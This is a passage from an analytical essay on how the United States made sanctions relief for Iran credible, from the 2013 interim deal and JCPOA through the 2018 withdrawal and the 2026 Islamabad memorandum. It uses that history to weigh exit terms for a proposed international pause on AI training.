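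A coalition enforcing a pause would be asking Beijing to give up a source of national power, as Washington asked Tokyo to do. If coalition members kept training, China would watch its position decline and might fear waiting, much as Japan's naval planners did. Article XII of the MIRI draft would add to the danger by allowing the coalition to disable or seize a holdout's hardware, because a government that expected to lose its data centres would have a strong reason to use them quickly.

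Another parallel is geographic, since Taiwan makes nearly all of the processors that China would be denied. Conquering Taiwan would probably not solve China's chip shortage, because TSMC's plants rely on foreign machines and memory that the coalition could withhold. But China might still gain from conquest by depriving its rivals of the same chips. Retaliation short of war is more likely, and China has already retaliated over the existing chip controls.

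A small holdout might be as dependent as Japan was, but it would have no comparable navy and nothing to conquer. It could smuggle chips or rush a training run, though it would have little chance of breaking the embargo by force.

Exit terms would therefore reduce the risk of escalation most for a state that could accept a pause but expected the embargo to continue even if it paused. They would reduce that risk much less for a government that saw pausing as defeat. Where nuclear weapons already make war unlikely, the main benefit of exit terms may be discouraging a rushed training run.

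A coalition could also slow the target's decline during negotiations by supplying some of what it was withholding. Hull's unsent draft would have done this with fuel for civilian use. This would be harder with AI chips, because a chip sold to run hospital software can also train a frontier model. The coalition would have to supervise how the target used the chips.

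## How the 2015 Iran deal made sanctions relief believable

Hull never offered Japan his temporary exchange of fuel for a partial withdrawal. In November 2013 the United States and five other powers agreed a similar temporary exchange with Iran, which led to a full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015. Iran's leaders deeply distrusted Washington, yet they accepted tight limits on their nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

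The dispute was about uranium enrichment, which increases the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 5% or less and bombs need about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce both. In 2002 satellite images exposed an enrichment plant that Iran had hidden at Natanz. Iran always denied wanting a bomb, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, eventually concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003.

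### The pressure on Iran's oil

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, after Iran refused to suspend enrichment. They were mild at first, but in June 2010 the Council banned sales of conventional arms to Iran and made some financial restrictions compulsory. Pauly notes that the 2010 resolution connected Iran's oil revenue to its nuclear work, which allowed the European Union to impose an oil embargo in 2012. The EU also cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments, and barred European insurers from covering Iranian oil shipments.

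The United States had banned its own trade with Iran in the 1990s, so it turned to secondary sanctions, which penalise third-country firms for doing business with the target. According to Rhodium Group's *Iran Sanctions*, anyone who settled oil trades with Iran's central bank after June 28, 2012 risked penalties under a law that President Obama signed on New Year's Eve 2011. Countries could qualify for an exemption by significantly reducing their purchases of Iranian oil, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Obama exempted 20 of them in 2012. The exemption was also a form of coercive assurance, since a buyer that cut back could expect to keep its access to American finance.

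Iran exported 2.6 million barrels of oil a day in 2011 and just under 1.3 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *Under sanctions, Iran’s crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015). EU countries had been buying nearly 600,000 barrels a day, so their embargo explains less than half of the fall. The rest came from cuts by other buyers, who faced American penalties and had trouble finding insurance.

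Iran's oil revenue also fell, though the exact amount is unknown. EIA's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) puts it at $95 billion in 2011 and $69 billion in 2012. The agency later called the 2012 figure an upper bound because it assumes Iran gave no discounts and received hard currency for every barrel. The International Energy Agency put the 2012 loss at about $40 billion, according to MEES's *Sanctions Cost Iran $40Bn In 2012, IEA Says*. Congress also passed a law in August 2012 that locked Iran's oil income in foreign accounts, so Iran could not freely spend what it earned.

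Pauly reports that Iran's economy shrank by 9% between 2012 and 2014 and that inflation reached 40%, although economic mismanagement contributed.

### Secret talks and a smaller demand

American and Iranian officials first met secretly in Oman in the summer of 2012. Accounts differ on who went. Pauly says that Jake Sullivan and Puneet Talwar, two Obama aides, met a delegation under Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, Saeed Jalili. In an interview reported by Informed Comment (2015), Ali Akbar Salehi, who was Iran's foreign minister in 2012, recalled that deputies led both sides. He said that the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had approved the contact and that the Americans were astonished it was happening.

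William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, took over the American side of the secret talks with Iran in March 2013. He flew in unmarked government planes and kept the trips off his public schedule, according to an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2015). Secrecy gave both governments time to explore a bargain before opponents at home could attack it.

Washington also reduced its demand. The Bush administration had insisted that Iran stop enriching before talks could begin, and in 2009 Obama repeated the demand that Iran end enrichment. The former American negotiator Robert Einhorn told Al-Monitor (2014) that the secret channel began after Obama sent word that he could accept a limited enrichment programme within an otherwise acceptable deal. Einhorn added that the message was "not a specific quid pro quo."

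In the formula, this concession reduces *C*, the cost of complying, but does not change *r*, the chance of punishment after compliance. A simpler explanation for the deal than Pauly's is therefore that the powers finally asked for something Iran could accept. LSE's *The Iran nuclear deal* (2015) raises the related question of why the powers had to accept enrichment at all if sanctions were so effective.

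Pauly replies that the offer was old. In 2006 the powers had already told Iran that a final agreement could allow some enrichment on its own soil, and Iran had still refused. Richard Nephew, who worked on sanctions at the State Department, told him that Iran had "pocketed" enrichment long before the JCPOA talks. But the 2006 offer required Iran to suspend enrichment first, so it was not equivalent to the later one. Iran may also have found the later offer easier to believe because it came from the US president, through a private channel.

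### Separating the nuclear sanctions from the rest

The United States had been adding sanctions on Iran since 1979, over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as the nuclear programme. Iranian negotiators feared that Washington would lift a nuclear sanction and then reimpose it on other grounds. Obama therefore limited the talks to the nuclear issue, and this meant deciding which sanctions were nuclear-related.

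Sanctions on Iran's central bank were the hardest to resolve. Washington had officially cut the bank off over money laundering, though Gary Samore, Obama's arms control coordinator, admitted to Pauly that "of course it was aimed at the nuclear issue." Iran would not accept a deal that left the bank isolated. The negotiators compromised by keeping the money-laundering label while unfreezing the bank's foreign assets and reconnecting it to SWIFT.

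The UN resolutions had also combined nuclear and missile restrictions. The negotiators solved this by drafting a new resolution that replaced the old ones but kept some limits on missiles. Its wording was the last thing they settled before Iran agreed to the JCPOA. They also disagreed over what to call the relief. The Americans wanted "suspension" and the Iranians wanted "termination", so they chose "lifted".

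Like Iraq and Libya before it, Iran worried about the consequences of confessing. The IAEA wanted answers about Iran's past weapons work, but American officials already knew most of the story from intelligence, so they did not insist on a full account. Iran acknowledged its dealings with the A. Q. Khan network and let inspectors take samples at a military site, but never admitted that it had sought a bomb.

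### An interim deal that either side could reverse

The interim agreement of November 2013 was small. Iran stopped enriching above 5%, diluted its stock of 20% uranium and installed no new centrifuges. In return, between January and November 2014 it gained access to $7 billion of its frozen money, about 7% of its 2011 oil earnings. The main oil and banking sanctions remained. The EU suspended its ban on insuring Iranian oil shipments, but the EIA thought this would help little because many buyers had already found other insurers.

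The powers could stop releasing money if Iran cheated, and Iran could enrich to 20% again if the money stopped, so neither side had to trust the other very much. Over several months, Iran could see that Washington was able to deliver relief, and inspectors could see that Iran was observing the limits. The negotiators had given themselves six months to reach a final deal and extended the arrangement twice.

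### Holding back Congress and Israel

Most American sanctions on Iran were in statutes that only Congress could repeal, and Republicans controlled Congress from January 2015. But the statutes let the president issue renewable waivers, each of which suspended a sanction for between 30 days and a year without repealing it.

Iranian negotiators saw that a later president could abandon the deal, and Nephew recalled them asking, "What if a Republican takes over?" On March 9, 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could undo an executive agreement with "the stroke of a pen". Obama's officials told the Iranians that American agreements usually survived a change of president, and that a president who broke this one would face criticism from the rest of the world.

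The administration then negotiated a law that let Congress review the deal but made it hard to block. The Senate passed the law 98 to 1 and the House 400 to 25, two months before negotiators finished the JCPOA. Congress had until September 17, 2015, to disapprove the deal, but Obama could veto a disapproval resolution, and opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The law showed Iran that Obama could deliver the waivers, but it did not bind his successor.

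Israel could have ruined the talks by bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Between 2010 and early 2012, its leaders seriously debated a strike. The Obama administration tried to keep control of the decision by refusing to supply the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs that an effective attack required. It also shared its own strike plans with Israel and timed visits by senior officials so that an attack would embarrass Israel's main ally. Samore said that at one point a new American official was arriving every week.

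### Does assurance explain the timing?

Pauly argues that these signals, together with the pressure, explain why Iran conceded when it did. He rates each period as follows.

| Period | Did Iran concede? | Credibility of the threats | Severity of the threats | Credibility of the assurances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Partly | High | High | Low |
| 2006 | No | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 2009–2011 | No | Medium | Medium | Low |
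| 2012–2015 | Yes | High | High | High |

Assurance and pressure both rose in 2012, so their effects cannot be separated using these ratings. The clearest comparison is the period after 2018, when Iran faced similar economic pain without assurance and made no new concessions.

The first row counts against Pauly's argument, as he admits. After American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, Iran suspended enrichment and halted an organised project to build five warheads, although the United States had promised it nothing. Some weapons research continued in secret. This fits the weaker claim that enough fear can produce a limited and reversible concession with very little assurance. The negotiations that followed with Britain, France and Germany failed in 2005, partly because the United States did not take part and Iran had no reason to think a European promise would restrain the Americans.

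Pauly's most distinctive evidence is that Iran began negotiating after the danger of an Israeli strike had passed. He argues that if threats alone explained Iran's behaviour, it should have negotiated when the danger was greatest. But the Israeli debate faded at almost the same time as the EU embargo and the American penalties on oil payments took effect, and the first meeting in Oman took place that same summer. The United States was also making its own threat of force more explicit. Iran may therefore have felt more threatened by sanctions and the United States even as the danger from Israel receded.

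Some of the assurances also came too late to explain why Iran sent officials to Oman in 2012, when the talks began. Congress passed its review law in May 2015, and the negotiators agreed on the wording of the UN resolution that July. These steps can help explain why Iran accepted the deal in 2015.

A rival explanation for the deal is that economic pain and an election were enough. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to seek sanctions relief. During the campaign, he said it was good for centrifuges to spin "provided people's lives and sustenance are also spinning". In a televised debate that month, even Ali Akbar Velayati, Khamenei's foreign policy adviser, attacked the rigid negotiating style of Jalili, a fellow candidate. Brookings' *Resolving the Impasse over Iran's Nuclear Program* interprets this as an admission that inflexibility had brought hardship. In December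 2013 remarks quoted by Jadaliyya, Obama said that sanctions had brought Rouhani to power.

Rouhani's election cannot have started the talks, because the secret channel opened before it. American officials confirmed this to Al-Monitor in *Burns led secret US back channel to Iran* (2013), and the former Iranian president Hashemi Rafsanjani said the same in a 2015 speech translated by MEMRI. Sanctions also did not make Rouhani's victory inevitable. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, points out that the result might have been different if another reformist had stayed in the race or the conservatives had united behind one candidate.

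Still, most of the progress came after Rouhani won. He and Obama exchanged letters in August 2013, and the interim deal followed within four months. ThePrint credits the secret talks with convincing Rouhani that Washington was negotiating in good faith. If so, his election and the American assurances reinforced each other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Make no mistake, America* similarly argues that sanctions helped Rouhani win but were not the only reason Iran negotiated.

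The evidence best supports a narrower claim than Pauly's. Pressure gave Iran a reason to look for a way out, and Rouhani's government was more willing to take one. Assurance then helped determine whether the two sides could finish a deal. Iranian negotiators wanted to go through, name by name, which companies and banks would get relief and how it would work. They would have had little reason to do this if pressure alone had decided the outcome. However, most of the testimony about the talks comes from American officials with a policy to defend, and few internal Iranian records are available to check it.

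Iran never came to trust the United States. Khamenei let his officials sign the final agreement even though he had warned them three months earlier, in April 2015, that once the other side had achieved its objectives, "they will laugh at us."

### What the JCPOA lifted, and for how long

The powers tied the main relief to Implementation Day, the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. Iran had to remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, limit enrichment to 3.67% and send nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. It also had to remove the core vessel from its unfinished reactor at Arak and fill the vessel with concrete. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Iran eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile before relief began.

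The order of events protected both sides. Under *Annex V*, the implementation plan published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU would pass its repeal of sanctions and the American president would sign his waivers before Iran had finished its part, but neither would take effect until the IAEA reported that it had. Iran could therefore read the legal documents in advance, and an international agency rather than Washington decided whether Iran had complied. The IAEA issued its report on January 16, 2016, and the State Department confirmed that day that American relief was in force, in a notice republished by ENEWSPF (2016).

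"Lifted" covered several legal arrangements, some much easier to reverse than others.

| Sanctions | What changed in January 2016 | Planned permanent end |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on Iran | The Security Council terminated all seven but kept some restrictions, including on missiles | October 2025, unless sanctions had already returned |
| EU economic and financial sanctions | The EU terminated the regulations and suspended the policy decision behind them | October 2023 at the latest |
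| US executive orders | The president revoked four and part of a fifth | Immediate, though a president could issue new ones |
| US secondary sanctions in statute | The president waived them | The administration would ask Congress to end them by October 2023 |
| US ban on most American trade with Iran | It stayed, with exceptions such as passenger aircraft, carpets and food | None |

The fourth row describes the weakest part of the bargain. Iran shipped out its uranium before it received the main relief, while the United States promised only that almost eight years later, after two presidential elections, it would "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate." Until then, relief would lapse unless presidents kept signing waivers.

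The American promises were also looser than the European ones. The EU said it would not reimpose the sanctions it had ended, except through the deal's dispute procedure. The US administration made the same promise, but only "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". The deal also required American officials to support it in public, but a footnote limited this requirement to senior members of the administration, which left out the senators who had written to Tehran.

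### How snapback worked

The powers feared that Iran would take the relief and then cheat. Restoring UN sanctions would normally require a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Their solution was snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions quickly if the target breaks the deal. It appears in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which also reproduces the JCPOA, and works as follows:

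1. A participant complains to the Joint Commission, a body representing all the parties, which has 15 days to resolve the issue.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have another 15 days. The board's opinion is not binding.
3. The commission considers that opinion for up to five days.
4. If the complainant is still dissatisfied and considers the breach significant, it may notify the Security Council.
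5. The Council then votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it adopts none within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return.

In the fifth step, the Security Council votes on whether to continue the relief, so any permanent member can use its veto to restore sanctions rather than block them, and Iran's friends cannot stop it. Without extensions, the whole process takes about 65 days.

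Iran had no equal remedy. It could complain to the Joint Commission and, as a participant, notify the Council, but the Council's vote could only restore sanctions on Iran. No procedure could force Washington to renew a waiver or compensate Iran for lost trade. Iran's one recourse was to stop meeting its own commitments, and it declared in advance that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to do so. But restarting its centrifuges would give the other side a reason to use snapback.

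One argument for this imbalance was that Iran could resume enrichment on its own, whereas the powers had spent years assembling a coalition for sanctions. Snapback also made relief easier for the powers to defend at home. But it raised Pauly's assurance dilemma, because one government could complete the procedure alone, leaving Iran less protected if that government acted in bad faith.

Iran expected the other parties to provide some of the protection that the deal's text did not. Colin Kahl, an adviser to Vice President Biden, told Pauly that the Iranians believed the United States would isolate itself if it broke the deal. They underestimated secondary sanctions, which can make European firms leave Iran even if their governments want them to stay.

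### Why banks stayed away

The Congressional Research Service reports that most buyers of Iranian oil returned and that exports were soon back at 2.5 million barrels a day. Total petroleum exports, a broader measure, peaked at 2.8 million barrels a day before the United States left the deal, according to EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*. Pauly puts Iran's economic growth in 2016 at 13.4% and attributes it largely to oil and gas. The relief was real, so Iranian complaints that the deal had brought nothing were exaggerated.

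Banking recovered much less. The Hoover Institution describes banks as "highly sceptical" of business with Iran even after the sanctions ended. This is over-compliance, in which firms refuse legal business for fear of penalties. American regulators had fined international companies billions of dollars for breaking sanctions, and one mistake could cost a bank far more than it would earn in Iran.

Firms could easily violate the remaining sanctions by mistake. American relief applied to foreigners, so American banks still could not handle most Iranian business, and a foreign bank had to keep its Iranian payments out of the US financial system. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests, also stayed under sanctions for other reasons. Before the deal, Washington had encouraged the belief that the Guards were involved everywhere in Iran's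 economy, to frighten firms away from legal trade. Nephew later regretted this because the belief outlasted the sanctions it was meant to strengthen.

The Obama administration tried to explain the new rules to companies, as it had told Iran it would. Officials could tell a bank what was legal, but they could not make it lend. Khamenei complained that Iran still had trouble with banking and bringing its money home, and he accused Washington of arranging this. Over-compliance by banks is a simpler explanation, though the effect on Iran was the same. Suppliers of AI chips might be just as cautious after an embargo ended if some restrictions on the same customers remained.

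Doubt about the future also affected long-term investment more than short-term trade. A refinery can buy a cargo of oil and finish the deal within weeks, but a factory or an oilfield takes years to repay its investors. Resolution 2231 offered these investors limited protection. If sanctions returned, they would not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier, provided the work was consistent with both the old resolutions and the new one.

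Donald Trump took office in January 2017 after promising to tear up the deal. On his officials' advice, he at first kept renewing the sanctions waivers, reportedly with reluctance, so the relief legally continued. Anyone considering a long-term investment in Iran now depended on him to keep renewing the waivers, which he wanted to stop doing.

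## What followed when the United States withdrew relief from Iran

On May 8, 2018, Trump announced that the United States was leaving the JCPOA. The next day Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Iran was nonetheless about to lose most of the sanctions relief it had received in return.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports that the administration justified withdrawing by citing the limited duration of some restrictions and Iran's continued "malign activities". The caps on enrichment and on the uranium stockpile would end in January 2031, and limits on centrifuges would loosen years earlier. Trump also objected that the deal ignored Iran's ballistic missiles and its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, both of which Obama had deliberately left out of the talks. None of these objections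 depended on Iran having broken the deal.

Trump gave officials up to 180 days to restore the sanctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026), the Treasury began ending the exceptions for carpets, food and passenger aircraft in June 2018. The United States restored the last of the lifted sanctions on November 5, when the Treasury also blacklisted more than 700 people, companies, ships and aircraft. Iran had received the main American relief for less than three years.

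### A larger demand and a weaker promise

On May 21, 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands for a new agreement. Iran would have to stop enriching uranium altogether, open every site in the country to inspectors, and stop developing nuclear-capable missiles. It would also have to withdraw its forces from Syria and end its support for Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis in Yemen. Pompeo offered more in return than Obama had, including full diplomatic relations and an end to the main sanctions, and said he would prefer a treaty. But relief would come only after Iran visibly changed its policies.

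In the formula, the new demands raised *C*, the cost of complying, and the withdrawal raised *r*, Iran's estimate of the chance that it would be punished even if it complied. To make Iran comply, additional pressure had to outweigh both increases.

The pressure was severe. By most estimates, Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million by late 2019. Washington also kept adding sanctions on new grounds. It designated the Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organisation in April 2019, restricted Iran's trade in metals in May and sanctioned the supreme leader's office in June. Iran's negotiators had feared this in 2015. A later president who wanted to restore the nuclear deal would have to decide which of the new measures counted as nuclear sanctions.

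The stated goal of this "maximum pressure" campaign was an expanded accord, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Iran did not negotiate one during Trump's first term. Supporters could reply that the 2020 election cut the campaign short. Administration officials also argued that it left Iran with less money for missiles and armed groups. That would be a success for prevention even if the campaign failed as compellence, though Iran continued its missile program and its support for armed groups.

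### Why Europe could not keep the bargain alive

Britain, France and Germany wanted to preserve the deal. In August 2018 the EU updated its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions. It had little effect, because it could not make companies trade with Iran and risk American secondary sanctions. The French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project that month.

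In January 2019 the three governments set up INSTEX, a company meant to let trade with Iran continue without money moving into or out of the country. A European firm buying from Iran would pay a European firm selling to Iran, and a matching company in Iran would settle accounts between the Iranian traders. INSTEX completed only one transaction, a sale of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

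Pauly argues that a partner with smaller demands can reassure a target, but this assumes the partner can deliver something the target values. European governments kept their legal promises, but European firms made their own decisions, and most feared Washington more than they valued business with Iran. The withdrawal largely isolated the United States diplomatically, as Iran had expected, but this did little to help Iranian exporters.

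### Iran's nuclear steps

Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for a year after Trump's announcement. In May 2019 Washington ended the exemptions that had let some countries keep buying Iranian oil. Rouhani then gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil and banking benefits, and when they failed, Iran began to exceed the limits.

| Date | What Iran did | What the JCPOA allowed |
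|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stockpile cap and enriched to about 4.5% | About 203 kg of uranium, at 3.67% |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment there until 2031 |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Ended the IAEA's additional inspection rights; total stockpile near 3,000 kg | Additional inspections; about 203 kg |
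| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% | 3.67% |
| August 2022 | Held about 56 kg at 60% | None |
| June 2025 | Held about 441 kg at 60%, in a total stockpile of about 9,900 kg | None; about 203 kg in total |

By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran's stock in June 2025 was enough for about ten. Iran would still have had to build the weapons, but the deal had kept it much further from having them.

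An earlier report by the Congressional Research Service says Iran reduced its compliance from mid-2019 in response to increasing sanctions. The early steps fit that account, because they were small, announced in advance and easy to undo. Iran presented them as a way to make the other parties keep their commitments.

Iran's steps in 2021 are harder to explain by sanctions alone. Its parliament ordered 20% enrichment after gunmen killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, and Iran announced 60% enrichment days after an explosion at Natanz. It blamed Israel for both. By April 2021 the United States also had a president who wanted to return to the deal. Iran may have been building leverage for the talks, retaliating for sabotage, or moving closer to a weapon, and higher enrichment could serve all three purposes.

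### The search for a guarantee

Joe Biden took office in January 2021, and in April American and Iranian officials began indirect talks in Vienna on restoring the JCPOA. But Biden left the Trump sanctions in place and blacklisted hundreds more people and companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not withdraw again, and American officials answered that no president could bind a successor.

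That answer was correct for the kind of agreement on offer, which rested on executive waivers, so the negotiators and outside experts considered several substitutes.

| Substitute | How it would have helped | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty approved by the Senate | A later president would find it harder to disown | Biden had no prospect of the 67 votes needed, and Trump had left a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 |
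| A statement of support from Congress | Iran would know that legislators accepted the deal | It would bind nobody, and 49 of the 50 Republican senators opposed the deal in March 2022 |
| A trial period for relief | Iran could sell oil and receive payment before completing its own steps | It would test Biden's promise and not his successor's |
| Protection for firms with existing contracts | Companies would have time to finish their business if Washington withdrew | A successor could cancel the protection, and banks might still stay away |
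| Storing centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them | Iran could restart quickly if Washington broke the deal | It would give Iran a means of retaliation but no compensation, and give other countries less warning of a bomb |

Storing the centrifuges was the only one of these that did not depend on American politics. It also shows why guarantees are hard to design, since a concession that is easier to reverse takes less trust to make but is worth less to the coercer.

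The talks failed for several reasons besides the missing guarantee. In early 2022 the parties came close to agreeing on a text without a binding American commitment, so Iran was apparently willing to accept something less. They then argued about the terrorist designation of the Revolutionary Guards and about an IAEA investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. In March, after invading Ukraine, Russia delayed the talks by demanding protection for its trade with Iran. The talks broke down later that year, during Iran's violent crackdown on protests, which made sanctions relief harder to defend in Washington.

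### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

Trump returned to office in January 2025, ordered maximum pressure again, and opened new talks with Iran in April. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before a planned sixth round of talks. American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22, and a ceasefire followed within days. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites, in violation of its safeguards agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

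Relief from UN sanctions had outlasted the American withdrawal. The Trump administration had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council replied that a country that had left the deal could not invoke snapback. Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal. On August 28, 2025, less than two months before their right to use snapback expired, they notified the Council that Iran was in significant breach. They offered to delay snapback if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

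The parties did not agree on a delay. On September 19 only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old UN resolutions returned on September 27. Russia and China called this legally invalid. Iran argued that the Europeans had no right to punish it for reducing its compliance because they had failed to deliver the economic benefits they had promised.

Snapback worked as intended, since Iran's friends could not veto it. It also ended what remained of Iran's sanctions relief, seven years after the United States had left the deal. The Europeans had a strong case that Iran was far outside the deal's limits, but Iran could answer that it had been complying with them when the United States reimposed the first sanctions.

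### War, and an agreement about the order of steps

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, ending a further round of American-Iranian talks. On the first day they killed Khamenei, who had reluctantly approved the 2015 deal. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April.

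On June 17 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, a framework for a final deal to be negotiated within 60 days. Five days earlier, a senior American official had said that Iran would get nothing for signing or negotiating, and that relief would follow only when Iran gave up nuclear material or dismantled facilities, according to IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026). In KQ2's *US releases official agreement with Iran* (2026), another official compared the arrangement to a "dial" that Washington would turn as Iran's behaviour improved.

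The text was more generous. In the version an official read to reporters, published in Axios' *READ* (2026), the Treasury would issue waivers for Iranian oil exports "immediately upon the signing". The copy in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) uses the same words. Five measures were to begin before the two countries negotiated anything else:

- an end to the fighting
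- an end to the American naval blockade, within 30 days
- safe passage for commercial ships through Hormuz
- waivers for oil sales and the banking, insurance and transport they need
- access to Iran's frozen funds, by procedures still to be agreed

The final deal would bring larger benefits, including a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion and the end of all American and UN sanctions on an agreed schedule. Iran reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons and agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Until the final deal, it only had to keep its nuclear programme as it was.

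The officials' description therefore fit the final deal much better than the opening exchange, in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would let it sell oil. That exchange resembled the interim agreement of 2013, because either side could reverse its part quickly. But the memorandum was much less precise. It provided for "an executive mechanism" to monitor compliance without saying who would sit on it or how it would settle disputes. In 2016, by contrast, an IAEA report had triggered the sanctions relief.

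The two governments soon disagreed about what they had exchanged. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the United States tied the release of frozen assets to future commitments, while Iran claimed that some had already been released. Vice President JD Vance announced that nuclear inspectors would return, and Iran's foreign ministry replied that Iran would cooperate only as its existing agreements and laws required.

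Congress had less say than in 2015. The law it passed that year requires the president to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress, and bars him from easing statutory sanctions during a 30-day review. Vance said the administration did not think the memorandum needed approval and had a Justice Department opinion saying so. Skipping the review made the relief faster, but it also deprived Iran of the signal Obama's officials had tried to send, that Congress had examined the relief and failed to stop it.

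A promise to end all sanctions would have been much harder to keep than a promise to waive some. Under a 2010 law that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the president can end that law's main sanctions only after certifying that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles. Without that certification, Congress would have to change the law. In 2026, Congress instead extended another sanctions law, due to expire that year, until 2031.

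### What happened to the oil licence

On June 22 the Treasury announced General License X, which allowed the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil until August 21. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Iran had committed to allow open transit through Hormuz and to admit IAEA inspectors (Reuters, *US lifts Iran oil sanctions in first major step toward deal*, 2026). The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes the licence as the first broad authorisation of trade in Iranian oil since the 1970s.

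The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, revoked the licence on July 7, 45 days before it was due to expire. OFAC's *General License X1* (2026), which made the revocation, gives no reason for it. In April, Washington had simply declined to renew an earlier wartime licence for Iranian oil already at sea, as Republic World's *'Will Not Renew General License on Russian, Iranian Oil'* reports.

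Hours before the United States revoked the license in July, projectiles struck three tankers in the strait. A US official said that Iran's actions there were unacceptable and had to have consequences, according to AP's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). The memorandum was "entirely performance-based", according to a quotation in Gokmen's *US revokes license authorizing sale of Iranian oil* (2026). Officials gave Iran's actions in the strait as the reason for the revocation, and none cited a nuclear violation.

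After the revocation, firms that had relied on the licence had until July 17 to wind down existing deals but could not buy or load any more oil. Any payment owed to a sanctioned Iranian seller had to go into a blocked account in the United States, so a refinery could receive its cargo without Iran receiving the money. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) had warned that companies considering the new licences must prepare for rapid changes in American policy.

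Whether Iran had broken the memorandum depends partly on how one reads it. Iran had promised its "best efforts" to arrange safe passage, free of charge for 60 days, and to discuss the strait's future administration with Oman. Mint's *Trump calls Iran govt 'cancer'* reports that Iran had told ships to follow a route along its own coast, and that the three tankers were sailing near Oman's. Eytan Gilboa, an Israeli scholar quoted in The Media Line's *The Strait That Broke the Deal*, thinks Trump understood the text to guarantee free passage and Iran understood it to leave Iran in control. Iran said it was carefully keeping its commitments. Even on Iran's reading, firing on tankers is hard to reconcile with promising its best efforts to keep them safe.

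This withdrawal differed from the one in 2018. Ending relief for a country that inspectors say is complying raises *r* and makes future promises less believable. Ending it after an attack on shipping mainly raises *t*, the chance of punishment for defiance, as a conditional promise requires. But this works only if the target agrees that it defied. With nobody to judge the dispute, Iran could treat the revocation as more evidence that Washington took relief back whenever it liked. American officials had encouraged this view by saying they could revoke the benefits at any time, according to JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*.

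The United States bombed more than 80 targets in Iran that night, and Iran attacked American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait. Pamuk, Slattery and Ramadan (2026) reported in *Trump says interim accord to end Iran war is 'over'* that on July 8 Trump called the accord "over". An analyst quoted by Del Valle and Dymova in *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions* thought Washington had lost some of its leverage by revoking the waiver. The waiver was the main benefit Iran stood to lose by walking away from the talks.

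### Tighter sanctions and the talks of late 2026

On August 24 Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast. Its purpose was to make Iran reopen the strait and accept a durable peace, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026). But Bessent's department also said it would "sever every economic lifeline" until Tehran stood alone, so an official there could reasonably wonder whether the aim was a settlement or isolation.

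That day OFAC suspended five long-standing licences, listed in its *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026), that covered personal remittances, conferences, sport, academic exchanges and some teaching abroad. On September 8 it suspended others for payments to fly over Iran, aircraft safety, emergency repairs to ships and aircraft, and temporary visits by civil aircraft. Two days later it adopted a presumption of denial for individual licence applications, except where the law required approval or in cases such as a risk to life.

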